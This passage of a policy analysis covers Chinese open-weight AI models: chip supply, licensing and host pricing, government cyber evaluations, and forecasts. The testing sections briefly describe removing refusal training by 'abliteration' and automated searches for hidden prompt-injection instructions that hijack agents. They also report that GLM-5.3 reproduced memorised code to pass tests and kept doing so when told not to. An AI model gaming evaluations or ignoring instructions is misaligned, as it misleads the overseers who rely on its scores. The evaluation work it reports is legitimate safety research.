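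Production is even further behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap in spending is smaller. Luong's figure of less than $40 billion for Chinese groups in 2025 may be too low, because the companies Luong lists for it do not include ByteDance, and Luong also cites a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion.

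The most relevant measure for the argument about hosts is how many users China's chips can serve. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips in Zhengzhou. If used only to answer requests, the cluster could cover 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens. China would need ten to twenty such clusters to serve its own users, and more to serve foreign users.

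Chinese chips are also better at serving models than at training them. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips when serving a model, and eight to ten when training a frontier model. Training requires more calculation and constant communication across the whole cluster. The shortage is therefore worst in training, which is also where publishing weights helps least.

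### Scarcity as a reason to keep a model closed

Scarce chips could just as easily make developers more secretive, because each model takes more of their limited computing capacity. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would need about 49 days for a training run on the scale of Kimi K3's, while the same number of GB300s could do it in about five. The final run may also be only a fifth or less of the computing a new model takes, with the rest going to experiments and post-training. A company that has used its chips for most of a year on one model has a lot to protect. Luong similarly argues that American laboratories keep their weights private partly to protect expensive training methods.

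Chip shortages raise the cost of building a model, but the developer has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to release the weights. The decision then depends on how much more it could earn by keeping the model closed. A shortage limits those extra earnings because a company with few chips can serve only so many customers.

A chip shortage is a good reason for a developer to let other companies run its model, but it doesn't explain why the developer would let anyone download it. A developer with too many customers can raise its prices, as Zhipu did. It can also give the weights privately to a few large hosts, which would bring in foreign chips without a public download. Other motives are needed to explain public release, such as the wish to become known and foreign customers' distrust of Chinese APIs. Moonshot's licence for K3 also suggests that a shortage isn't enough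 of an explanation, since Moonshot started charging large hosts just when it was turning users away.

### Developers with many chips and few

If scarcity drives openness, the companies with the most chips should be the most closed.

| Developer | Evidence on its chips | Flagship weights |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | AI budget of about $23 billion for 2026, with chips a main expense | Never released |
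| Alibaba | Has its own cloud, but was short of computing power in March | Released for one of seven Max models |
| Meituan | Trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips | Released |
| DeepSeek | Received about 16,000 Huawei chips, fewer than larger internet companies | Released |
| Moonshot AI | Stopped taking new users three days after launching K3 | Released |

ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot fit the pattern, but ByteDance also has a huge audience and a cloud business to protect, so its chip supply may have little to do with its choice. Meituan does not fit, since it had enough chips to train a very large model and released it on looser terms than Moonshot's. Meta is a clearer exception, because it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford and still released Llama's weights for years.

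Chip supply also doesn't easily explain Alibaba's changes in release policy. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August but withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November, and nothing suggests that its chip supply improved much in between. Its position against competitors remains the better explanation.

The shortage may still encourage Chinese developers to release weights by keeping their models behind the frontier. Keeping a model's weights secret is less valuable when competitors have better models, so the developer gives up little by publishing them. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. This indirect effect fits more past releases than the argument about hosts does. It fits the release of LongCat, which was never near the frontier, and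 Meta's release of Muse Spark Open, which Chinese open models had already matched.

### If chips became easier to get

American policy could change the chip supply fastest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Developers could then serve more customers themselves and train models closer to the frontier, both of which would make a closed flagship model more attractive. Before closing its flagship, a developer could wait longer to release weights or set stricter terms for companies that host its models. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, so Chinese chipmakers would also get less attention from developers. But foreign customers would distrust Chinese APIs as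 much as before, so companies that depend on those customers would still have a reason to release weights.

Growth in Huawei's output would have a more mixed effect. Developers would again need outside hosts less, but Huawei would have many more chips to sell and would want every leading model to run well on them. Beijing would then have a stronger reason to encourage developers to publish their weights, at least until the software for Huawei's chips matured. Liang reportedly expected doubts about that software to disappear within a year and production to remain the bottleneck for longer.

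That growth will probably not end the shortage soon, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

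Chip supply has already grown enough for a rough test of whether scarcity encourages developers to release weights. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), capacity at the Inner Mongolia site rose from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Over roughly the same period, MiniMax and Moonshot tightened their licences, as one would expect if scarcity had been keeping them open. But Alibaba released the weights of a Max model for the first time in August, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3. One site is also a poor guide to any developer's supply, because Huawei, which owns it, probably serves many customers there.

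Liang reportedly told investors in the spring that most of DeepSeek's computing power had arrived within the previous month or two, and that the company was buying every chip it could at a reasonable price. DeepSeek then published V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, still under the MIT licence. The stricter rules it posted in December depend on how dangerous a model is, not on how many chips DeepSeek owns.

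## How developers earn money from weights anyone can download

Customers pay for access to models they could download for free because running a model themselves takes more technical skill and means renting AI chips (Fortune, 2026). But they can pay a company other than the developer to run it. The MIT licence, for example, lets any company sell access to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash without paying DeepSeek.

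### Six sources of income

| Source | What the customer buys | Developers that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| API | Tokens processed on the developer's chips | Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek |
| Subscriptions and apps | A monthly plan for a chatbot or coding tool, or use of a consumer app | MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu |
| Cloud services | Rented machines, storage and other computing | Alibaba |
| Private deployment | Help with installing and running the model on the customer's own machines | Zhipu (less than before), Moonshot |
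| Licence fees | Permission to sell access to the model | Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu |
| Investment | Shares in the developer | Moonshot, DeepSeek |

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax earn most of their revenue from their APIs, though MiniMax also earns more than a third from apps. Alibaba can earn money from renting out servers even when the customer pays nothing for the model. Moonshot has the widest mix of revenue sources. Its engineers also help Chinese companies such as AsiaInfo Technologies and Kingsoft Cloud deploy its models, according to Sacra.

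All these companies face a home market where customers are less willing to pay for software. Luong reports that Beijing partly offsets this by subsidising API access to models and buying licences for trained models.

Reputation brings in customers and investors. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff in a letter that overseas revenue had grown almost fourfold since one model launch (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and the number of paying subscribers had reportedly risen by 170%. The model was also better than its predecessor, so openness can't explain all of the growth. By June 2026 Moonshot was starting its third fundraising in six months, according to Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). Investors can fund several generations of models this way, but they expect the other sources of income to grow eventually.

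### How hosts undercut the developer

A third-party host has to cover the cost of running a model but not of training it, so it can profit at a price that would leave the developer with a loss.

V4.1-Flash is a good example because DeepSeek publishes its prices and many hosts sell the same model. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat, gives the launch prices, which were unchanged in October. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 14 other companies selling the September version. The table shows prices per million tokens. Cached input is text the server has already processed and can reuse with less computation.

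| Seller | Cached input | New input | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, peak hours | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.184 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.092 |
| SiliconFlow | about $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.092 |
| DeepInfra | about $0.004 | $0.14 | $0.42 | $0.073 |

The average uses Artificial Analysis's mix of seven cached input tokens to two new ones and one output token:

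average = 0.7 × cached price + 0.2 × new input price + 0.1 × output price

DeepInfra charges 21% less than DeepSeek's off-peak price and 60% less than its peak price. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defined peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, Beijing time. DeepSeek charges the most during the Chinese working day, so a customer in New York pays the off-peak price throughout local office hours.

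How many tokens DeepSeek would need to sell to recover its costs depends on what remains of the price after it has paid to run the model:

tokens needed = training cost ÷ (price per token − running cost per token)

Suppose V4.1-Flash cost $50 million to develop. This is a round number, and the results change in proportion to it. Suppose also that running the model costs about 6.9 cents per million tokens. That is 75% of the off-peak price, and Zhipu spends roughly the same share of its API revenue on computing. Suppose DeepSeek sells 5 trillion tokens a day, within Cunningham's estimate of 3 to 10 trillion.

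| Price charged | Left after running costs, per million tokens | Tokens needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's peak price | 11.5 cents | 430 trillion | 3 months |
| DeepSeek's off-peak price | 2.3 cents | 2,170 trillion | 14 months |
| DeepInfra's price | 0.4 cents | 13,100 trillion | 7 years |

Flagship models last only about three months, so on these assumptions DeepSeek would recover its costs within that time only if it sold every token at the peak price. If it cut its price by a fifth to match DeepInfra, its margin would fall by five-sixths. The last row depends heavily on the running cost. At 5 cents per million tokens, DeepSeek could match DeepInfra's price and recover the $50 million in 14 months.

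Hosts do not always undercut the developer. In June, Token Monopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* priced a monthly workload of 150 million input and 30 million output tokens at $91 from DeepSeek and $160 from Baidu, the cheapest of 14 other hosts. DeepSeek then raised its prices, and by early September it charged $158 off-peak and $317 at peak for the same workload, compared with $273 at DeepInfra for the August version. Even after the increase, DeepSeek was the cheapest of eight providers per benchmark task, at $1.77 against $1.85 for Nebius, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. DeepSeek may run its larger model more efficiently than others can, since it designed the model and has plenty of traffic to spread its costs over.

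Hosts also make it harder for a developer to retire a model. DeepSeek planned to move V4-Pro customers to V4.1-Flash but reversed the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs (2026). If the move had gone ahead, customers who preferred V4-Pro could have bought it from another host.

Other companies can also sell subscriptions to a developer's open models. BestHub, an industry blog, says that ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud launched cheap coding plans built on open models and badly undercut the model developers' own API sales. If so, ByteDance has been making money from its competitors' open weights while keeping its own best models closed.

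### Charging the hosts

Moonshot's new licence for Kimi K3 seems to have stopped hosts from undercutting its list price. In June, Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* listed 22 providers of Kimi K2.6, which was released under the older terms. Eleven were cheaper than Moonshot for the same workload, the cheapest by 22%. The K3 licence requires most hosts to sign an agreement, and in November no host in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* had a lower list price than Moonshot. Nebius and Databricks cost less per benchmark task, however, so hosts can still compete on how efficiently they handle requests.

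In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. It had already signed similar agreements with smaller cloud companies, and Alibaba was seeking such terms for its own open model. Moonshot and the American companies had not agreed on how to divide the revenue, who could see customers' data or how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. Moonshot needs a way to check because it can count tokens on its own API but has to rely on a host's records for the rest. By 24 November Amazon was offering K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, but the terms are not public.

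A 30% share of outside hosts' revenue from K3 could be worth more to Moonshot than selling the tokens itself. If customers spent $100 million on K3 through outside hosts, Moonshot would receive $30 million without using any of its own chips. If it had kept the model closed and all those customers had used its own API, it would have taken in $100 million but, at Zhipu's margin, kept only about $25 million after computing costs. At a 60% margin, it would have kept $60 million, and licensing would earn more only if fewer than half the customers would have come to Moonshot. Under an MIT licence like DeepSeek's, the developer would get none of the $100 million.

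The licence still lets some large users pay nothing. Fortune reported that Cursor, an American coding software company, used an earlier Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 agent. A company that built a similar product on K3 would usually owe Moonshot no fee.

### Why closing alone is difficult

Suppose Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have equally good models, and all three would earn more if none of them published weights. If Zhipu alone closes its model, its customers can switch to a host that sells Kimi or Qwen. Zhipu can charge at most roughly the price of the best open model plus whatever its own model's extra quality is worth to the customer. Because its model is no better than the others, Zhipu can't raise its price, and it loses the customers who want to run the model themselves.

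Each developer would therefore prefer the others to stop releasing weights first. The last one still releasing them would gain the most, because everyone who wanted to download a strong model would have to use its model. This incentive to wait hurts the developers as a group but benefits their users.

Prices in late 2026 mostly fit this account. Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored three points higher on Artificial Analysis's index in October. Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed, but the model had no clear lead over Kimi, and its output tokens cost less than half as much.

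A closed model also has to compete with open models that are somewhat weaker but much cheaper. Lv compares DeepSeek's V4-Pro with Grok 4.6, a closed model that SpaceXAI released on the same day in August. Both ranked in the top tier, but V4-Pro cost less than a seventh as much. Lv expects such price gaps to reduce closed developers' margins and drive away outside programmers who might have built on their models.

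A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a long lead over open models. A three-month lead is too short, because many customers can wait for an open model to catch up. If the developer stayed a year ahead of every open model, customers with demanding work would have to pay its price or accept much worse results. If it then closed its weights, it would mainly lose customers who refuse to use a Chinese API at any price.

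Consolidation could have the same effect by leaving fewer developers to compete. Some large groups already have stakes in their competitors. Alibaba is a shareholder in Moonshot, and Meituan, which has its own LongCat models, led a Moonshot funding round this year. A shareholder with stakes in several developers would lose less if one of them stopped releasing weights, because some of the customers who left would go to the others. But Alibaba also earns money by hosting open models, which gives it a reason to want weights released.

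The developers could also agree to stop releasing weights, but any company outside the agreement would gain by continuing to release its own. Xiaomi, Meituan and the American companies Meta and Nvidia would all have to join. Beijing could force the Chinese companies to act together by refusing export licences, but it has no such power over the American ones. Without an agreement, developers can more easily tighten their model licences than stop releasing weights. Moonshot and Alibaba began charging large hosting companies within about three weeks of each other last summer, and users could still download both models.

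### What each compromise protects

| Choice | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed weights | Sales in the first weeks, when interest is greatest | Sales after hosts get the model |
| Restricted licence | The price, and a share of hosts' income | Sales to companies that run the model internally or build it into a product |
| Open small models, closed flagship | All sales of the flagship | The reputation that comes from having the best open model, and customers who need to run a flagship themselves |

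The value of delaying the release of a model's weights depends on how soon the developer launches its next model. Moonshot sold K3 for 99 days before launching its successor, and for the first 11 it was the only seller. Holding back the weights for longer could have extended that period to six weeks, more than two-fifths of K3's time as the flagship. The delay would have done little harm to Moonshot's reputation for openness if users trusted it to release the weights eventually.

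A restricted licence suits a start-up with too few chips, if hosts are willing and legally able to sign it. Keeping the flagship's weights private gives the strongest protection and suits a company such as Alibaba that can sell through its own cloud. However, free models soon catch up, as one of Alibaba's own small models did last summer. Developers can also combine these choices. Alibaba restricted the licence for Qwen3.8-Max and left image and video input out of the published version.

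### Rising costs and cheap marketing

One view is that rising training costs must eventually end free release, because no company can keep giving away such expensive models. Interconnected calls Moonshot's wish to charge hosts understandable for this reason. A June 2026 essay on 钛媒体 describes openness as a form of "delayed closure", in which companies attract developers with free models, then tighten commercial terms once those developers depend on the models.

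The opposing view is that publishing weights is cheap marketing. The developer has to train the model anyway, and publishing the file costs almost nothing. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads worldwide in Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, passing American models for the first time. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one user may download a file many times and a host may serve thousands of customers from one copy. The number of hosts is better evidence of commercial interest. Fourteen companies were selling V4.1-Flash less than three months after its launch, and each was promoting DeepSeek's model to its own customers at its own expense.

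Prices suggest that a developer can publish weights without having to sell cheaply. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to Luong. These figures assume three input tokens for each output token. On the same mix, customers now pay $4 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as for GPT-6.1 Sol, even though they could download Kimi's weights. Moonshot has thus more than tripled its price in nine months while continuing to publish its flagships. Higher running costs may account for most of the increase, since K3.1 Pro uses more than three times as many parameters per token as the K2 models did.

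The marketing view explains more of what developers have done so far. Rising costs have mainly led them to stop letting companies host their largest models, such as K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, commercially without paying. Private users can still download these models for free. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is an exception, but Meituan has a large delivery business to fund it. The cost argument will become stronger as developers become better known, because a famous company gains less from another free release. Start-ups will then need hosts to pay them enough to make up for lost sales. If Moonshot goes ahead with its Hong Kong listing, its accounts may provide the first good evidence of whether hosts pay that much.

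## What outsiders learn from released Chinese weights

Government testers also download published weights, and like most downloaders they pay the developer nothing. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded Zhipu's model from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. Tests like this are the best public evidence of how far Chinese models trail American ones, and they would be much harder to do if a developer kept its flagship model's weights private.

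### What testers can do with the weights

Someone who tests a model through an API is also testing the provider's filters, its hidden instructions and any changes it has made since the last test. DeepSeek may have served a stronger model under the name V4-Pro in November than in August, so a repeated test could have measured two different models. A downloaded copy stays the same, so a second laboratory can check the first one's results.

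Testers can also alter a downloaded model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Testers can also retrain the model on examples of hacking to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

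Researchers study a model's internals by recording the numbers it calculates in each layer, changing some of them and seeing how the answer changes. They might look for signs that the model detects a test and behaves differently because of it. AISI has a team for this kind of work, some of which is impossible without the weights.

CAISI used only some of these freedoms on GLM-5.2, running the model without a provider's filters but leaving its trained refusals in place. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused during ten tasks that involved writing working attack code. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, since an attacker could remove the refusals too.

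CAISI tested the abilities of American models on non-public versions with the service's safeguards switched off. It needs nobody's permission to test a Chinese open-weight model.

### From test scores to months

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score with a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

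chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4-Pro at 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4-Pro would succeed half the time, Opus 4.6 about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. Among American models, CAISI found that V4-Pro most resembled GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results showed a much smaller gap, with V4-Pro matching Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them used non-public tasks.

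| Benchmark | Tasks public? | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests, but the pattern doesn't prove that it did. The two public tests are also easier, and scores bunch together when every model gets most of the answers right. Or DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that favored its model.

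Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and about as well in cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the frontier overall.

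Careless handling of the Chinese models does not explain these gaps. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Zhipu's reported scores on two public benchmarks. It also used Zhipu's own prompt for the mathematics tests, where the scores would otherwise have been 5 to 10% lower.

### Kimi K3 and the gap in cyberattacks

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 was significantly below the newest American models but above GLM-5.2. It did not express the gap in months.

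One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a faulty version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never got V8 to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

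The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into. On average, K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable American models. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is firmer evidence. The network had no defenders, so the one success shows that K3 can attack a small, badly protected company, but it is little evidence of whether K3 could attack a bank.

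K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The estimates for the other models draw on several benchmarks and have a narrower margin of error.

AISI separately compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. It estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI calls this gap preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. It cautioned that the estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

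Zhipu took about four months to come within five percentage points of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57%, and Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3, launched in August, at 52%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 took control of the program on eight of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 did so on none.

### When the test itself is wrong

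The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that marks the answers. The institute's software had also mostly failed to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. After the testers changed three settings, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 rose to 3.37.

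Other testers' results for the same model show that the second figure is about right. Zhipu's own figure of about 8.7 points held up well against CAISI's, which was about 9.8, counting the best of three attempts at each task. If the model had been closed, Zhipu could have changed the service between tests, and outsiders could not have been sure whether a difference in scores came from the model or the test.

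Small differences between models' scores still mean little. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench scores range from 17.5% in the first Japanese test to 24% in the joint British and American one, although its weights never changed. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 in July is only slightly larger than that 6.5-point range.

A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. A working attack proves that the model can produce one, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong tools or gave up too early. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

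### What the weights leave hidden

A released model may not be the developer's best. Outsiders know about the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that is stronger at hacking only because Moonshot chose to report it, and only Moonshot can test it. Any estimate based on published weights is therefore a minimum for what the developer can do.

Developers also rarely publish their training data, which makes it hard to tell skill from memory. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had planted in well-known open-source programs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one and look for what has changed, but this works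 only on code the model has already seen.

Irregular then told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Cutting off internet access doesn't help either, because the memorized code is in the weights. American closed models behave similarly, so this doesn't necessarily give Chinese models an advantage in a comparison. But it means scores on public code overstate what all of these models could do with unfamiliar software. ExploitBench has the same weakness, since the software flaws it tests and their fixes are public.

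Memorization explains less of Irregular's other results. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen long attack scenarios in simulated networks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that suite as of the end of 2025. Closed models began solving scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer.

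### What developers explain about methods and cost

Technical reports and model cards help outsiders understand why a model improved. In the GLM-5.3 model card, Zhipu attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. Readers can conclude that post-training alone can more than double a model's score on ExploitBench.

Some of this information appears only with the weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that Zhipu published the footnotes on its benchmarks on 25 August, when it published the weights. On one hacking test, Zhipu had adjusted the time limit for each model's speed, so slower models got more time. Anyone repeating the test from the launch announcement alone could have got a different score without knowing why.

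Outsiders learn less about the cost of training. They can estimate the compute used in the final run only if the developer discloses how many training tokens it used, as Meituan did for LongCat-2.0. Even then, they don't know what the company paid for its chips.

The cost of using a model is easier to check. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and so may not need the better model.

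### Estimating the gap without weights

If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models, outsiders could still test the models through an API, as they can with Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. That would give them a fair idea of how well the models do ordinary work. But a refusal could come from a filter that the developer can switch off for its own staff, and the developer could block a government tester's account.

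If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, testing on private benchmarks would be affected most. CAISI deliberately avoided the Chinese companies' APIs when it tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. To run PortBench on a closed Chinese model, it would have to send the tasks to the developer's servers, where the company could keep them and train on them. CAISI could write new tasks each time, at some expense, or use public tests instead. The V4-Pro evaluation suggests that losing independent private tests would matter, since the developer's figures put the model two months behind the frontier and CAISI's put it eight months behind.

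Chinese institutions could provide some of the missing information. CAICT, a research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Concordia tested DeepSeek's models with and without guardrails and reported the models' faults frankly. However, foreign governments would have to take such results on trust, and the institutions could test only what the companies let them access.

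Chip counts would show roughly how large a model China could train. They are imprecise even for a single site, as shown by the wide range in Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. They also would not reflect progress like Zhipu's last summer, when it turned GLM-5.2 into a far better hacking tool in two months without a new base model. Papers might explain such a method, if the company still published them, but not how well the resulting model worked.

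If a Chinese company kept a model to itself, with no API, outsiders could learn about it only from papers, chip counts and leaks.

### The same information as technique

American developers can read everything CAISI reads. Meinhardt and colleagues credit DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 with a particularly effective version of the "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Chinese developers favour the design because it saves computing power, but a competitor with many more chips can use it to build a larger model. SiliconANGLE reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 with two open-source tools, which anyone can use. One of them speeds up reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error.

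Published weights also let foreign intelligence services practise attacks on Chinese systems. CAISI has software that automatically searches for instructions that would hijack an AI agent if hidden in an email, for example. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open models, but not for as long as closed American ones. An attacker with the weights can run such a search in private for as long as necessary, then use the instructions it finds against a Chinese company whose products are built on the same model.

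Because outsiders learn from released weights, Beijing has a reason to restrict them apart from lost sales, though a fairly weak one today. Withholding weights would not stop techniques from spreading unless officials also restricted papers and training tools, and Chinese developers learn from one another through the same publications. The reason would be stronger if a Chinese model took the lead. American companies could then use its weights for distillation, generating as many answers as they liked to train their own models, and the developer could not stop them by suspending their accounts.

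## Forecasts and the signs that would confirm them

For almost two years, analysts have predicted that Chinese developers would stop releasing the weights of their flagship models, and the developers have kept releasing them. The failed predictions show which considerations forecasters weighed wrongly, but they are weaker evidence that the releases will continue, because Chinese models trailed American ones for almost all of that time.

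### What forecasters expect

Some expect developers to keep releasing the weights of their flagship models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that open models give the Communist Party too many political advantages for it to abandon them, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published a week after Xi's July 2026 speech. An April 2026 Taipei Times article predicted that open Chinese systems would dominate for years, even as companies changed how they made money.

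Kendra Schaefer of Trivium gave the best economic argument for this view on the Trivium China Podcast in July. Companies everywhere want cheap AI that they can control, and American developers offer few competitive models of that kind. Earlier Chinese successes abroad, such as TikTok and the shopping app Temu, had to compete with larger American rivals, but Chinese developers have this market nearly to themselves. Schaefer said that a permanent export ban would waste the most momentum China had ever gained.

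Schaefer's own, more cautious forecast was that developers would be required to wait between launching a model and releasing its weights. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* likewise advised businesses that summer to stop assuming that every Chinese model would be available everywhere, immediately and with weights. In July, Goldman Sachs instead predicted "paid weights", meaning that developers would charge cloud companies for hosting models that the public could still download, according to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026).

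A longer delay before releasing weights or a stricter licence is attractive because either can serve as a compromise. Moonshot technicians told a writer for The Strategist in May that their research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue a closed model would bring. A licence that charges hosts gives each team part of what it wants, and a delay gives officials time to examine a model without banning it.

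The boldest forecast that Chinese developers would close their models for commercial reasons came in April 2026, in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. Alibaba had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni as closed models, and Zhipu had done the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk attributed the shift to a lack of funding. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, and the Chinese state was spending heavily on chips but very little on the companies that train models. ChinaTalk argued that small open models might win customers abroad but would never pay for a gigawatt data centre.

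Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a slower version of this argument in the spring. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he expected fewer companies to publish near-frontier models, and considered Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu financially precarious if they carried on as they were. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to run into funding trouble, perhaps before the end of the year, and that their models would start to fall behind three to nine months later.

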